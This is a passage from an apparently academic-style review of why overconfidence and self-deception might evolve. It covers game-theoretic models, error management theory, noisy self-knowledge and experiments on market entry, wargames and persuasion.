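*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) gives a more general result for players who choose what looks best to them. If players cannot see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the true payoffs, in which each player's action is a best response to what the others do. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) explains why hidden errors bring no advantage. If nobody can tell the types apart, accurate and mistaken players face the same mixture of opponents. Accurate players already make the best response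 to that mixture, so mistaken players cannot do better.

A mistaken player can do as well as an accurate one, as in Gannon and Zhang's model when players can't see each other's confidence. In the Johnson-Fowler model, hidden overconfidence does better than accuracy only because players follow a fixed decision rule.

Dekel and colleagues found that when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, so players cannot be stuck with less than they could achieve together. The example above can still settle at 15.51 rather than 16 because Heifetz and colleagues allow only one kind of distortion, measured by t. Dekel and colleagues allow every kind of preference, including those of newcomers who treat the established population as everyone else does but cooperate with one another. Such newcomers could destabilise a population of optimists who work too hard.

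Dekel and colleagues also showed that, when players do not randomise, their conclusions mostly hold if preferences are almost always or almost never visible. The exception is that some inefficient equilibria that are stable when preferences are completely hidden can become unstable if players have even a tiny chance of seeing each other's preferences.

These models leave open the empirical question of how often people can see each other's biases. Heifetz and colleagues suggest two ways a bias might become known. The first is repeated contact. Suppose the optimist from the example meets a realist who knows nothing about him and begins with an effort of 4. The optimist responds with 4.26, the realist then cuts back to 3.93, and the optimist moves to 4.28. Their efforts are now nearly what they would have been if both types had been visible from the start, although the realist has only reacted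 to the optimist's effort.

The second is a person's manner. Realists could copy a show of optimism if it carried no penalty, so Heifetz and colleagues assume that false appearances do carry one. They cite the economist Robert Frank's argument that a person able to suppress automatic reactions, such as blushing after a lie, might also react more slowly to danger. In their model, a player loses c times the square of the gap between his apparent and true bias. With A = 10, b = 0.5 and c = 1, selection produces a true bias of 0.42 and an apparent bias of 0.53. Lowering c to 0.1 leaves the apparent bias at 0.53 but reduces the true bias to 0.15. Rivals learn how much true optimism lies behind a given appearance, so the exaggeration does not fool them, but anyone who stopped exaggerating would seem less optimistic than he was. These signals reveal how boldly a player will act, whereas Sally's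 difficult course revealed her ability.

### False beliefs about markets

The optimists in these models never learn from their results. A model by He and Libgober describes people who do learn, but who start from a false assumption. In its main example, two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose that production is free and the price is 12 minus total output, apart from random variation. Two accurate firms each produce 4 units, sell them at a price of 4 and earn 16.

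Now suppose one firm believes that each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5. It produces 6 units. Its accurate rival recognizes this belief and cuts its own output to 3, so the price is 3. The mistaken firm earns 18 and the accurate one 9. Experience does not correct the error, because the mistaken firm sees a price of 3 at a total output of 9 and concludes that the price would be 7.5 if nobody produced anything (7.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 3). Its theory predicts the average price perfectly. The firm's mistake concerns how the market works, so it may still be accurate about its own costs and abilities.

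A firm can earn the same profit through an "illusion of control", the belief that the price depends only on its own output. It also chooses 6 units if the price it expects at each output is the one that would result from its rival's best response. He and Libgober show that such illusions can be especially successful when conditions vary and people adjust their false beliefs to each situation. In one example, two situations are equally likely, and the payoff is the chance of a good outcome. Players with an adjustable illusion average 40% against accurate players, who average at most 35% against each other. No single fixed belief guarantees more than 32.5%.

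Learning can also make the success of a false belief depend on how common it is. In another example from He and Libgober, two partners each invest 1 or 2 units. Each partner's return per unit equals their total investment, and investing the second unit costs, say, 5.5. Each partner earns 2 if both invest 1, and 2.5 if both invest 2. If only one invests 2, that partner earns 0.5 and the other earns 3, so players with accurate beliefs always invest 1.

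Mistaken players think that something reduces the return per unit by 6, so they explain the returns they see by overestimating how productive investment is. When they are rare, they mainly meet accurate players, become very optimistic about investment, and invest 2. They earn 0.5, while accurate players earn 2 from each other. When they are common, they mainly see the results of joint investment and become less optimistic. They still invest 2 with each other and earn 2.5, but they invest only 1 with an accurate newcomer, who therefore earns 2. The error thus fails when it is rare and succeeds when it is common, a reversal that a fixed bias could not produce.

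### Hopeful mistakes in the centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop the game and take the larger share of a pot, or pass and let it grow. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, studied a version in which the pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with each pass. After six passes it reaches 32, of which the first player gets 25.6 and the second 6.4. But the second player does better by stopping at the last turn and taking 12.8. Expecting this, the first player would rather stop one turn earlier and take 6.4 than be left with 3.2. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so a perfectly rational first player stops immediately and takes 0.4, though people in experiments rarely do.

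The players in this model reason only a few steps ahead and sometimes make mistakes. The simplest type aims for the largest payoff and ignores what the other player might do. A one-step reasoner responds to that type, a two-step reasoner responds to a one-step reasoner, and so on. Some reasoners may stop too early or too late by mistake, some err only by stopping too early, and "positively biased" ones err only by stopping too late.

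Saponara and colleagues set error rates to match people's behaviour in two earlier experiments. With a 19% error rate at each step of reasoning, positively biased one-step reasoners took over the whole population under strong selection. With a 6% rate, positively biased players made up more than 60% of the population. Players who always stopped immediately never became common. In a separate calculation for a very large population, again with a 19% rate, 60% of players were positively biased one-step reasoners and 40% did not reason about the other player at all. The bias had no noticeable advantage in a four-turn game. It succeeded over a wider range of error rates in an eight-turn game than in a six-turn one, because the pot could grow larger.

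This advantage does not come from commitment, since no player sees or responds to the other's bias. The bias is also a tendency to hold out for later, larger rewards, which does not require an inflated view of one's ability. All the players who reason step by step about their opponents make mistakes, so the result shows only that hopeful mistakes do better than other mistakes, not that they would do better than an accurate forecast of what the other players will do.

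He and Libgober's version of the centipede game does include accurate players, who can recognise the mistaken ones. The mistaken players believe an opponent is equally likely to stop at each of his turns, so they keep passing until the last turn. Suppose there are ten turns, each pass adds 1 to the total payoff, and a player who passes just before the other stops gets 2 less than if she had stopped. The average payoffs are as follows.

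| | Against an accurate player | Against a mistaken player |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate player earns | 0 | 5.5 |
| Mistaken player earns | 3 | 4.5 |

Two accurate players earn nothing because the first stops immediately. An accurate player who recognises a mistaken one keeps passing until near the end, which benefits both. As in the Hawk-Dove game, each type does better when it is rare. The population settles at 75% mistaken players, with both types earning about 4.1. The mistaken share rises with the length of the game and with the gain from each pass. If a player instead always gets nothing when the other stops, mistaken players earn less than accurate ones however common they are, because one player can then gain only at the other's expense.

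## Is a false belief needed, or only bolder behaviour?

In the Johnson-Fowler model, selection acts on behaviour, favouring individuals who claim more resources when the stakes are high. An individual might claim more because it overrates its own strength, or because it judges its strength accurately but is willing to fight at worse odds. Marshall and colleagues made this the centre of their objection in 2013. They distinguish a cognitive bias, a systematic error in what an individual believes, from an outcome bias, a systematic and always harmful departure from the behaviour that would be best for its fitness. A cognitive bias can be optimal if it produces the right behaviour, but an accurate belief can produce the same behaviour, so an evolutionary explanation of overconfidence has to show why selection would favour the false belief.

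### The threshold for acting

Suppose success brings a gain G, failure brings a loss L, and doing nothing brings 0. If the chance of success is p, the average payoff from trying is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L). With G = 3 and L = 1, the threshold is 1/4, so an attempt with a 30% chance of success is worth making even though it will probably fail.

The table compares three people who face these stakes. Two of them know the true chance of success but use different thresholds for trying. The third tries only when she thinks success is more likely than failure, but she multiplies the true odds by three, the ratio of G to L. If the true chance is 30%, the odds are 3 to 7, but she believes they are 9 to 7, which is a 56% chance.

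| True chance | Average payoff from trying | Accurate belief, 50% threshold | Accurate belief, 25% threshold | Inflated belief | Inflated belief, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | no | no | 25% | no |
| 20% | −0.2 | no | no | 43% | no |
| 30% | 0.2 | no | try | 56% | try |
| 40% | 0.6 | no | try | 67% | try |
| 60% | 1.4 | try | try | 82% | try |

If the five chances are equally common, the person with accurate beliefs and a 50% threshold earns 0.28 on average, and the other two each earn 0.44. The lowest earner has an outcome bias but no cognitive bias. The person with inflated beliefs has a cognitive bias but no outcome bias, and she makes the same choices as the accurate person with the 25% threshold.

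The two behaviours no longer match if the stakes change. If the loss from failure rises to 3, the correct threshold becomes 50%. An accurate person who recalculates tries only at 60% and earns 0.12 on average. Someone who still triples the odds keeps trying at 30% and 40% as well, and loses 0.24 on average. An accurate person who kept the 25% threshold would lose just as much, so accurate beliefs are an advantage here only if the person can adjust the threshold.

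The same substitution works in the Johnson-Fowler model. In the earlier worked example, the successful individual overestimated its own strength by 1 and claimed whenever it seemed stronger than its rival. An unbiased individual that claims unless its rival seems stronger by at least 1 makes the same choices. Even the visible optimists in Heifetz and colleagues' model, who gain because rivals hold back, do not strictly need a false belief. Someone who enjoyed effort for its own sake would work just as hard, and rivals would respond the same way.

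### Error management theory

According to error management theory, many human biases exist because one kind of mistake does more harm than the opposite kind. Missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm, for example, so engineers make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off over burnt toast. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue that natural selection has shaped human judgement in the same way.

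One of their examples is an animal that sees a long thin shape in a place with nine sticks for every snake. Moving away from a stick reduces fitness by 1 unit, and failing to move away from a snake reduces it by, say, 50 units. The animal should therefore move whenever the chance of a snake is above 1/51, or about 2.0%. Even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce the shape it sees, the chance of a snake is still about 2.2%, so the animal should move.

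Unequal losses from the two kinds of error can also favour doubt. Haselton and Nettle consider a woman judging whether a man would stay to help raise a child. If she loses 30 by wrongly trusting him and 5 by wrongly rejecting him, she should accept him only when she is at least 86% sure that he will stay. The theory therefore predicts optimism in some areas and pessimism in others. Haselton and Nettle extend it to positive illusions, arguing that an inflated belief in one's chances does better than an unbiased one when the loss from failure is small compared with the gain from success.

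In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) object that defining the adoption of a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true" merges belief with behaviour. An animal that retreats from a shape with a 2% chance of being a snake acts as if it had seen one, but it may correctly judge that the shape is probably a stick. McKay and Efferson give the example of a man in a bar for whom a missed opportunity is so much worse than a rejection that a 1% chance of success is enough to justify an approach. If he knows that 2% of women are interested in him, he will approach all of them and be turned down 98% of the time, even though his beliefs are correct.

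A man's boldness in approaching women is also weak evidence about what he believes. McKay and Efferson show that he would approach more women if he raised his estimate of how interested they are, how much worse a missed opportunity is than a rejection, or how often it is worse. Many combinations of these three beliefs would produce the same behaviour, and one of them could even favour caution if the other two outweighed it.

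Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tested how far unequal costs alone can change behaviour. In Zurich, 670 participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue, knowing that red had a one-in-three chance. Each also received a private hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions, a wrong guess of either colour paid 6 Swiss francs less than a correct one. In others, guessing blue when the state was red paid 12 francs less.

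A red hint raises the chance of red from 33% to 43%. With equal costs, that is below the 50% threshold, so an accurate player who wants to maximise average earnings always guesses blue. With unequal costs, the threshold falls to 6/(6 + 12), or 33%, and the same player follows the hint, guessing red about 47% of the time. Participants actually guessed red 16.9% of the time with equal costs and 58.8% with unequal costs. They may have exceeded the calculated 47% because a wrong guess of blue risked the larger loss. The costs changed their choices even though the quality of their information stayed the same.

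Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger a bias in belief. Some psychologists think that humans evolved to suspect hidden agents behind events because overlooking an enemy was worse than imagining one. In some sessions, the instructions described the payoffs in the red state as rewards and punishments that someone hands out. This wording had no detectable effect, though it may have been too mild to activate the bias. The experiment supports the view that the stakes can make people act boldly or cautiously without distorting what they believe, but it did not involve judgements of one's own ability.

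### Why might selection favour the false belief anyway?

Defenders of adaptive overconfidence accept that accurate beliefs could produce the same behaviour. In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues report Johnson and Fowler's proof that the overconfident individuals in their model behave like a fully informed rational actor who adds a specific "risk premium", an adjustment for risk, to every decision. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues count this in favour of the bias, because a biased individual can make equally good decisions with much less information.

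The bias spares an individual from working out the odds and payoffs at every meeting. But an unbiased individual can also avoid this by claiming unless its rival seems stronger by at least 1, a rule that needs no more information than the bias does.

Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues suggest that evolution might also have produced a bias in belief because it takes fewer resources to build or run, allows faster responses, or is easier to make from existing mental machinery. Selection also works by small improvements and cannot pass through worse designs to reach a better one, so a population could get stuck with a useful bias even if accurate calculation would be better. These are possibilities, and nobody has measured the resources involved. A shift in the threshold for acting might evolve just as easily as a shift in self-image, and it would do less damage elsewhere, since an animal that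 overrates its strength in fights may also misjudge which streams it can jump.

McKay and Efferson think that error management theory depends on some such limit on the brain. They discuss the tendency to hear approaching objects as closer than they are, which Haselton and Nettle attribute to the danger of being ready too late. McKay and Efferson point out that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get ready early. Mistaking the time is useful only if the brain cannot estimate it accurately, in which case erring early is safer. They add that this argument is hard to reconcile with a common view among evolutionary psychologists that the mind consists of many specialised systems. If those systems are independent, selection should be able to improve each one without harming the others. Accurate reasoning might still require too much brain tissue, but that would need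 separate evidence.

The size of the stakes should also affect how much accuracy selection produces. In a model from *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, the best degree of bias depends on the difference in harm between the two errors, while the best amount of resources to devote to telling situations apart depends on their combined harm. Making both errors ten times as harmful leaves the bias unchanged but increases the resources devoted to accuracy. A useful bias also doesn't have to be inherited. Fox (2024) proposes that people inherit an ability to adjust how much evidence they require, and that their particular biases come from experience.

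Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be Biased?*, applies the objection to optimism about one's own future. Suppose a woman puts her chance of success at 40% when it is really 20%. If the stakes make the attempt worthwhile at 20%, she would try even if she knew the true odds. The false belief could still help by making the risk easier to face, but Jefferson finds little evidence that optimism generally works this way. People who think they are unlikely to be mugged may be avoiding dangerous streets, or may see no need to avoid them. During an influenza outbreak at a college, unrealistically optimistic students reported weaker intentions to take precautions such as washing their hands. Optimism can also lead people to keep investing in a failing business, which increases the harm from failure, while the theory assumes that harm is low.

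Jefferson adds that people become less optimistic when they know they will have to justify their predictions, which suggests that they could have taken a more realistic view already. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training also significantly reduced overconfidence. These results make it harder to argue that the brain is incapable of better estimates, although they don't show that the bias can be removed entirely.

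McKay and Dennett's case for positive illusions avoids part of the objection. They argue that animals and people can guard against snakes and fires through "cautious action policies", which require no false beliefs. Positive illusions are a better candidate for a useful false belief because the belief itself may improve the outcome. Suppose G = 3 and L = 1, and a task has a 20% chance of success for someone who doubts herself but 30% for someone convinced she will probably succeed. The doubter would lose 0.2 on average by trying, so she is right not to. The believer gains 0.2 on average, although her belief is still false. An accurate person could do equally well by trying just as hard, so the argument depends on people needing inflated confidence to persist. Sincere overconfidence might also make a bluff more convincing, which changing the threshold would not do.

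The evidence that such beliefs improve outcomes is mixed. Jefferson cites a 1992 study by Taylor and colleagues, which found healthier behaviour among HIV-positive men who were unrealistically optimistic about AIDS. But she notes that the study did not clearly separate optimism from an illusion of control, and the students in the influenza outbreak showed the opposite pattern.

### Can noisy self-knowledge explain overconfidence?

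The debate so far assumes that people have inflated beliefs. Moore and Healy's explanation, based on imperfect information, casts doubt on some of the evidence. Studies often find that far more than half of drivers rate themselves above average, but people with no bias could produce that result.

Suppose that half of 100 new drivers are good and half are bad, and that none of them knows which kind she is. Good drivers never crash in their first year, while bad drivers have a 40% chance of crashing. After a year, 20 bad drivers have crashed and the other 80 drivers have not. Of those 80, 50 are good, so each can reasonably put her chance of being a good driver at 62.5%. So 80% of drivers think they are probably in the better half, and they are perfectly calibrated, since 62.5% of them are right.

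A hard task reverses the result. Suppose that half of 100 archers are good and hit a distant target 40% of the time, while the rest always miss. After one shot each, 20 have hit and 80 have missed. Of the 80 who missed, 50 are poor archers, so each archer who missed can reasonably put her chance of being a poor archer at 62.5%. As a result, 80% of the archers think they are probably in the worse half.

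The reversal that Moore and Healy found between easy and hard tasks counts against a general illusion of superiority, which should raise people's view of their rank on both. Error management theory could allow for the reversal if mistakes about hard tasks had worse consequences, but failing a hard quiz need not be worse than failing an easy one. Noise is less able to explain overprecision, which does not reverse in the same way.

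### Wargames and market entry

McKay and Efferson point out that an experiment can reveal a false belief only if it would make people behave differently than an accurate belief would. Researchers can also ask people what they believe and compare their answers with their behaviour.

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Johnson, McDermott and colleagues recruited 200 people to play the leaders of countries in a dispute over diamonds. Players could build up their industry and army, negotiate, or attack. Before playing, each predicted their rank among all 200. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100, but the average prediction was better than that. The more overconfident players were more likely to attack, and men were both more overconfident and more aggressive than women. Testosterone was related to expectations of success across the whole group but not within either sex, so its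 influence could not be separated from other differences between men and women.

These results favour a real cognitive bias over accurate beliefs combined with a bold threshold, because the players' predictions were inflated before the game began. They do not show that the bias caused the attacks, since players who already intended to attack might have become optimistic about the result. Jefferson raises this reversal of cause and effect as a problem for error management theory. The bias also did not appear useful, since those who expected to do best tended to do worst. In a follow-up, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) found that people who were more confident in their chosen policy for hypothetical international crises chose more aggressive policies. Because the crises had no real outcomes, the study cannot show how much of that confidence was misplaced.

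People may also overrate themselves when they start a business. In a 1988 survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, but only 39% said the same of other businesses like theirs. Starting a business might still be a reasonable bet on a large prize, whatever odds the entrepreneurs reported.

*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) reports an experiment that could separate the two explanations. Groups of 12 to 16 people repeatedly chose, without communicating, whether to enter a market in which a fixed number of firms could succeed. If the market had room for four, the four highest-ranked entrants shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10. With nine entrants, the five losers' losses equalled the winners' gains, and with more than nine the group lost money overall.

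Chance determined the players' ranking in some rounds, and performance on a quiz or a set of puzzles determined it in others. Players took the quiz or puzzles only after making all their entry decisions. The prizes and losses were the same in both conditions, so a general willingness to take risks should have led to equal entry, but more people entered when the ranking depended on skill. The difference was larger in sessions whose participants had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their earnings. Players also forecast how many others would enter, and most entrants expected to make a profit themselves while entrants as a group lost money.

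Camerer and Lovallo's experiment favours a false belief about relative skill over bolder behaviour alone, although some players might just have enjoyed competing on skill. The players' forecasts show that they had not overlooked the number of competitors. Camerer and Lovallo attribute the result to "reference group neglect", meaning that volunteers who came because they thought they were good at quizzes forgot that the others had come for the same reason.

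Noisy self-knowledge may explain part of the excess too. The textbook chapter *Overconfidence* describes an entry experiment in which Moore and colleagues (2007) varied how difficult it seemed to compete in an industry. Too many people entered when it looked easy, and too few when it looked hard. Participants gave too much weight to their own situation and too little to that of their competitors, who faced the same conditions. The noise explanation predicts this reversal, whereas a general tendency to overrate oneself would have produced too much entry in both cases.

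## Does believing one's own exaggeration make it more convincing?

In a contest, an individual who judges its strength accurately can often do as well as an overconfident one by choosing when to be bold. Persuasion may be different, because listeners judge the speaker as well as the claim. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. He argued that if animals often deceive one another, selection should favour those that detect deception. This should in turn favour deceivers that hide the truth from themselves, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious so as not to betray" what they are doing.

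### Trivers's hypothesis

Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* quotes Trivers on three ways liars give themselves away. They are nervous because they fear being caught. They try to control their nervousness, which can make them seem rehearsed. They also have to suppress the truth while inventing a plausible story, and the mental effort may show. A speaker who believes her own story has none of these problems.

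Von Hippel and Trivers added that self-deception can reduce retaliation if others discover the falsehood, presumably because people forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie. They also extended the idea from particular lies to a person's general view of herself. Someone who sincerely overrates her abilities will display more confidence than she should, and they argue that this brings many social advantages.

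Von Hippel and Trivers explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived by divisions within the mind, such as that between conscious and unconscious memories. The psychologist Steven Pinker admired Trivers's original sentence about self-deception but objected to treating every flattering error as self-deception. He reserves the term for people who also hold the accurate belief, as the traditional philosophical account does. Experiments on confidence generally measure only whether a belief is inflated, so they cannot show whether the person also holds an accurate one.

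A more practical objection is that people in laboratory tests spot lies only slightly more often than chance. If listeners are so easily fooled, a liar has little need to believe his own lies. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) reply that people do detect lies, but unconsciously, through bodily reactions and indirect judgements. They argue that people become consciously suspicious only when missing a lie would do more harm than showing distrust. Trivers replies that strangers, unlike friends and colleagues, cannot compare a speaker's behaviour with how he usually behaves.

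For self-deception to evolve as an aid to persuasion, three things must be true:

1. An incentive to persuade others raises people's private confidence.
2. Private confidence makes a claim more persuasive than the same claim would be as a bluff.
3. The gain from persuasion exceeds the harm from acting on a false belief.

Ana, the builder who finishes 70% of her jobs on time, illustrates the third condition. Suppose an ordinary contract is worth 10 to her. She wins 40% of contracts if she honestly promises 70%, 50% if she bluffs and promises 90%, and 60% if she sincerely believes the 90%, so she earns an average of 4, 5 or 6 per bid. But some clients offer 12 and insist on a fine of 50 for lateness. Ana is late 30% of the time, so she loses an average of 3 on these contracts. If she is bluffing, she knows this and refuses them. If she believes her own claim, she expects to be late only 10%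 of the time and to gain 7, so she signs. If she wins 60% of these contracts too, she loses 1.8 per bid on them. Self-deception therefore does better than bluffing only if fewer than about 36% of clients insist on the fine.

### Does an incentive to persuade raise private confidence?

Experiments on the hypothesis came decades after Trivers proposed it. According to Scientific American, this was partly because Trivers was a theorist who did not test the idea until he met von Hippel, and partly because most psychologists thought self-esteem and motivation were enough to explain why people flatter themselves.

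The main problem for such experiments is distinguishing self-deception from bluffing, because a person who claims 80% in public may privately believe 60%. Researchers therefore ask for a confidential estimate and pay for accuracy. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that he did well on a test. The experimenter asks what chance of winning a lottery ticket would need for him to prefer it to a bet on himself with the same prize. The experimenter then draws a ticket at random, and Ben gets it only if its chance of winning is at least as high as his answer. If he says 80% and the ticket has a 70% chance, he keeps the bet on himself, which he thinks has only a 60% chance. Exaggerating can only reduce his chance of winning, and it impresses nobody because nobody else sees his answer. A bluffer should therefore say 60%, while someone who has deceived himself will say more.

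Three studies used private, paid estimates of this general kind: *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019), *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019), and *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022). The last column of the table shows each effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. An effect of 0.31 means the average person with an incentive to persuade was more confident than about 62% of those without one.

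| Study | Participants | Incentive to persuade | Prize for accuracy | Effect on private belief | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and van der Weele | 288 in Munich, then 400 more | Half learned that they could earn €15 by convincing others they had done well on an intelligence test | €3 | 4.2 percentage points, then 6.4 | 0.31 (both samples) |
| Soldà and colleagues | 600 online, then 100 students | Half wrote an essay to convince others they had done well on a quiz before estimating their own score | Up to $2 per estimate online | 0.65 questions online, 1.7 in the laboratory | 0.11 (online) |
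| Schwardmann and colleagues | 473 competitive debaters | Tournaments assigned debaters at random to argue for or against a motion | €5 to €50 | Gap between sides of 7 points on facts and 6 on the strength of their case | 0.26 and 0.23 |

In the Munich experiment, participants estimated their chance of being among the top two in a group of four. Exactly half of them were, so calibrated estimates would average 50%. Averaging the estimates avoids the difficulty in the earlier example, where most drivers thought they were probably in the better half but their estimates would still average 50%.

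Participants who expected to persuade someone gave an average estimate of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% in the control group. Both groups were overconfident, so most of the excess arose without any special incentive to persuade. In the second sample the averages were 60.8% and 54.4%, and the incentive accounted for more than half of the excess. The difference in the first sample loses statistical significance if one leaves out a single control participant who gave an estimate of 5%, but the difference in the second was clearer. Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for signs that people inflated their beliefs to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy their expected success or to appear consistent to the experimenter, and found none.

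Soldà and colleagues gave participants a general knowledge quiz of 30 questions. Half then wrote the persuasive essay before estimating their score, while the others estimated first, without knowing that an essay would follow. Those who wrote the essay first were more confident about their score, even though accurate estimates were rewarded. If they had only been bluffing in the essay, they should have returned to an honest estimate.

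Among online participants, the incentive to persuade made score estimates more accurate. Those who estimated first put their scores 1.4 questions too low on average, while those who wrote the essay first put them only 0.6 too low. However, the incentive also made them overrate their rank more. Among the students in the laboratory, it turned a score underestimate of 1.6 questions into an overestimate of 1.3.

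The same experiment let some participants choose ten of their answers to check. Online, those who were about to write an essay chose questions of which they had answered 80% correctly. This was almost exactly their success rate on the whole quiz, so it is not evidence that they were looking for good news. Those who were about to estimate their score looked for possible mistakes and chose an unrepresentative set, of which they had answered 67% correctly. In the laboratory, the essay writers did favour flattering feedback, choosing questions on which they had done 12 points better than on the whole quiz. Soldà and colleagues had expected the effect on confidence to grow when people could choose their feedback, but found no clear evidence that it did.

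The debating study tested people with years of practice in persuasion. At four international tournaments, debaters learned which side they were on and had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they judged whether factual statements related to the motion were true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, they judged whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. Debaters knew their side had been chosen at random, so it was no evidence about the merits of the case, but their beliefs still shifted towards the side they were given.

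The gap remained after debaters spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments. It was then 5 points on facts and 8 on the strength of the case, neither clearly different from before the debate. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 also had no clear effect. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that debaters competing for the €50 prize lost an average of about €2 each compared with adjudicators who answered the same questions but had no side to defend.

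Even the larger prize gave debaters little incentive to avoid small exaggerations. Under the study's scoring rule, a debater who deliberately reported a figure 7 points above his true belief would have reduced his expected winnings by only about 25 cents. The stronger reason to trust the answers is that debaters gained nothing by exaggerating on a survey form.

These effects were much smaller than in most earlier experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven laboratory studies in which people had to argue a case, negotiate or give financial advice, and found that their own average effect was only about a fifth as large. They suggest that journals may have favoured striking results and that laboratory researchers may have chosen topics on which people easily persuade themselves.

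### Does private confidence make people more persuasive?

Confident people may also differ from others in looks, charm and other ways, so their persuasiveness may not come from their confidence. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore used a random draw to vary contestants' confidence. Before the interviews, a computer showed each of the 144 contestants a ball drawn from an urn. For contestants in the top two of their group, the urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones. For the others, the numbers were reversed. A contestant who saw a 60% chance of being in the top two should have raised that estimate to 82% after a black ball or lowered it to 33% after a red one. Each ball had a one-in-four chance of being misleading, so contestants who had done equally well could end up with very different beliefs.

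Each contestant then sat in front of an "employer" and stated in one sentence their chance of being in the top two. The employers, who earned money for accurate judgements, had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language. In the main version of the experiment, contestants who had seen a black ball received ratings 5.7 points higher than equally successful contestants who had seen a red one. Each extra point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 0.32 points.

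Part of the effect came from confident contestants claiming higher numbers. But when two contestants claimed the same number, the one with more private confidence was still rated higher, by about 0.29 points for each point of difference. On this estimate, if two contestants both said 80%, but one believed it and the other privately believed 60%, the sincere one would be rated almost 6 points higher. This is the closest test of Trivers's idea, although it is weaker than the comparison between the two ball colours because the contestants chose their own claims.

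The size of this effect also limits how much they could have gained from self-deception. The prospect of an interview raised their private confidence by 4 to 6 points, which would raise an employer's estimate by only 1 or 2 points. That could decide a close competition, but it would rarely get a weak candidate hired.

If self-deception is a defence against lie detection, private confidence should matter more when listeners are better at detecting lies. In a third of the sessions, employers spent three minutes learning to look for signs of lying such as fidgeting, face-touching and fast breathing. Contrary to the prediction, their ratings did not appear to depend on the contestants' private confidence. But by chance, very few contestants in these sessions received misleading feedback, which made it hard to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability, so the result is weak evidence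 for or against the prediction.

The other two studies offer weaker support. In the online experiment by Soldà and colleagues, reviewers guessed slightly higher scores for participants who had written the essay first (22.4 questions compared with 21.8), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for participants' actual scores. In the groups that had chosen their own feedback, the researchers estimated that each extra question a participant believed he had answered correctly raised the reviewers' guess by about 0.6 questions. This estimate assumes that the order of the tasks affected persuasiveness only through confidence. That may be wrong, since someone who has just soberly estimated her score might write a more cautious essay even if her confidence is unchanged. In the published abstract, Soldà and colleagues call this part of their evidence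 "suggestive".

At the debating tournaments, adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to speakers whose beliefs had favoured their side before they learned which side they would argue. Sides were assigned at random, so the comparison is fair, but the relationship was weak and could easily have been a coincidence. The most experienced debaters, who should be among the best persuaders, shifted their factual beliefs only about half as much as the others, although their confidence in their side's case shifted just as much.

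### Advisers who know they are exaggerating

Much public overconfidence may involve no self-deception. *Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) compared the judgements advisers gave to others with the advisers' private beliefs. Advisers expressed more confidence than people making decisions for themselves, and the increase came from deliberate self-promotion. They bluffed, reporting more confidence than they privately held, when others would judge their competence and they stood to gain from looking competent.

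Van Zant's results are compatible with those from Munich, because people can deceive themselves and bluff at the same time. Suppose an adviser with no audience would give a forecast a 60% chance of being right. Her private estimate rises to 64% before she meets a client, and she then tells the client 75%. Her report is 15 points too high, of which 4 are self-deception and 11 are bluff. Researchers could not separate the two from her public report alone, and they would miss most of the exaggeration if they recorded only her private estimate.

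Whether it is better to bluff or to believe one's own exaggeration probably depends on the setting. An adviser who gives a number in writing reveals little through her face or voice, so she can bluff more safely than a job candidate in an interview. Where bluffing is as convincing as sincere overconfidence, it is the better strategy, because the bluffer still knows the true odds when she makes her own decisions.

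### Overconfidence and social status

People also gain from a reputation for ability that lasts beyond a single conversation. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) found that group members gave overconfident people higher status, in both short-lived and long-term groups. They also found a link in the other direction, as participants prompted to think about gaining status rated themselves more highly on skills that bring status in business.

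In a two-year study of 894 schoolboys, those who overrated their sporting ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that cleverness may have mattered less than sport among teenage boys. The study followed the boys in ordinary life, but it cannot rule out that something else, such as good looks or an outgoing personality, made them both overconfident and popular.

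Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel (2022) point out in *The Cocksure Conundrum* that confidence looks much the same whether or not ability justifies it, because both kinds of people hold strong opinions and have a relaxed, self-assured manner. An overconfident person can therefore benefit from the trust that people place in those who are able.

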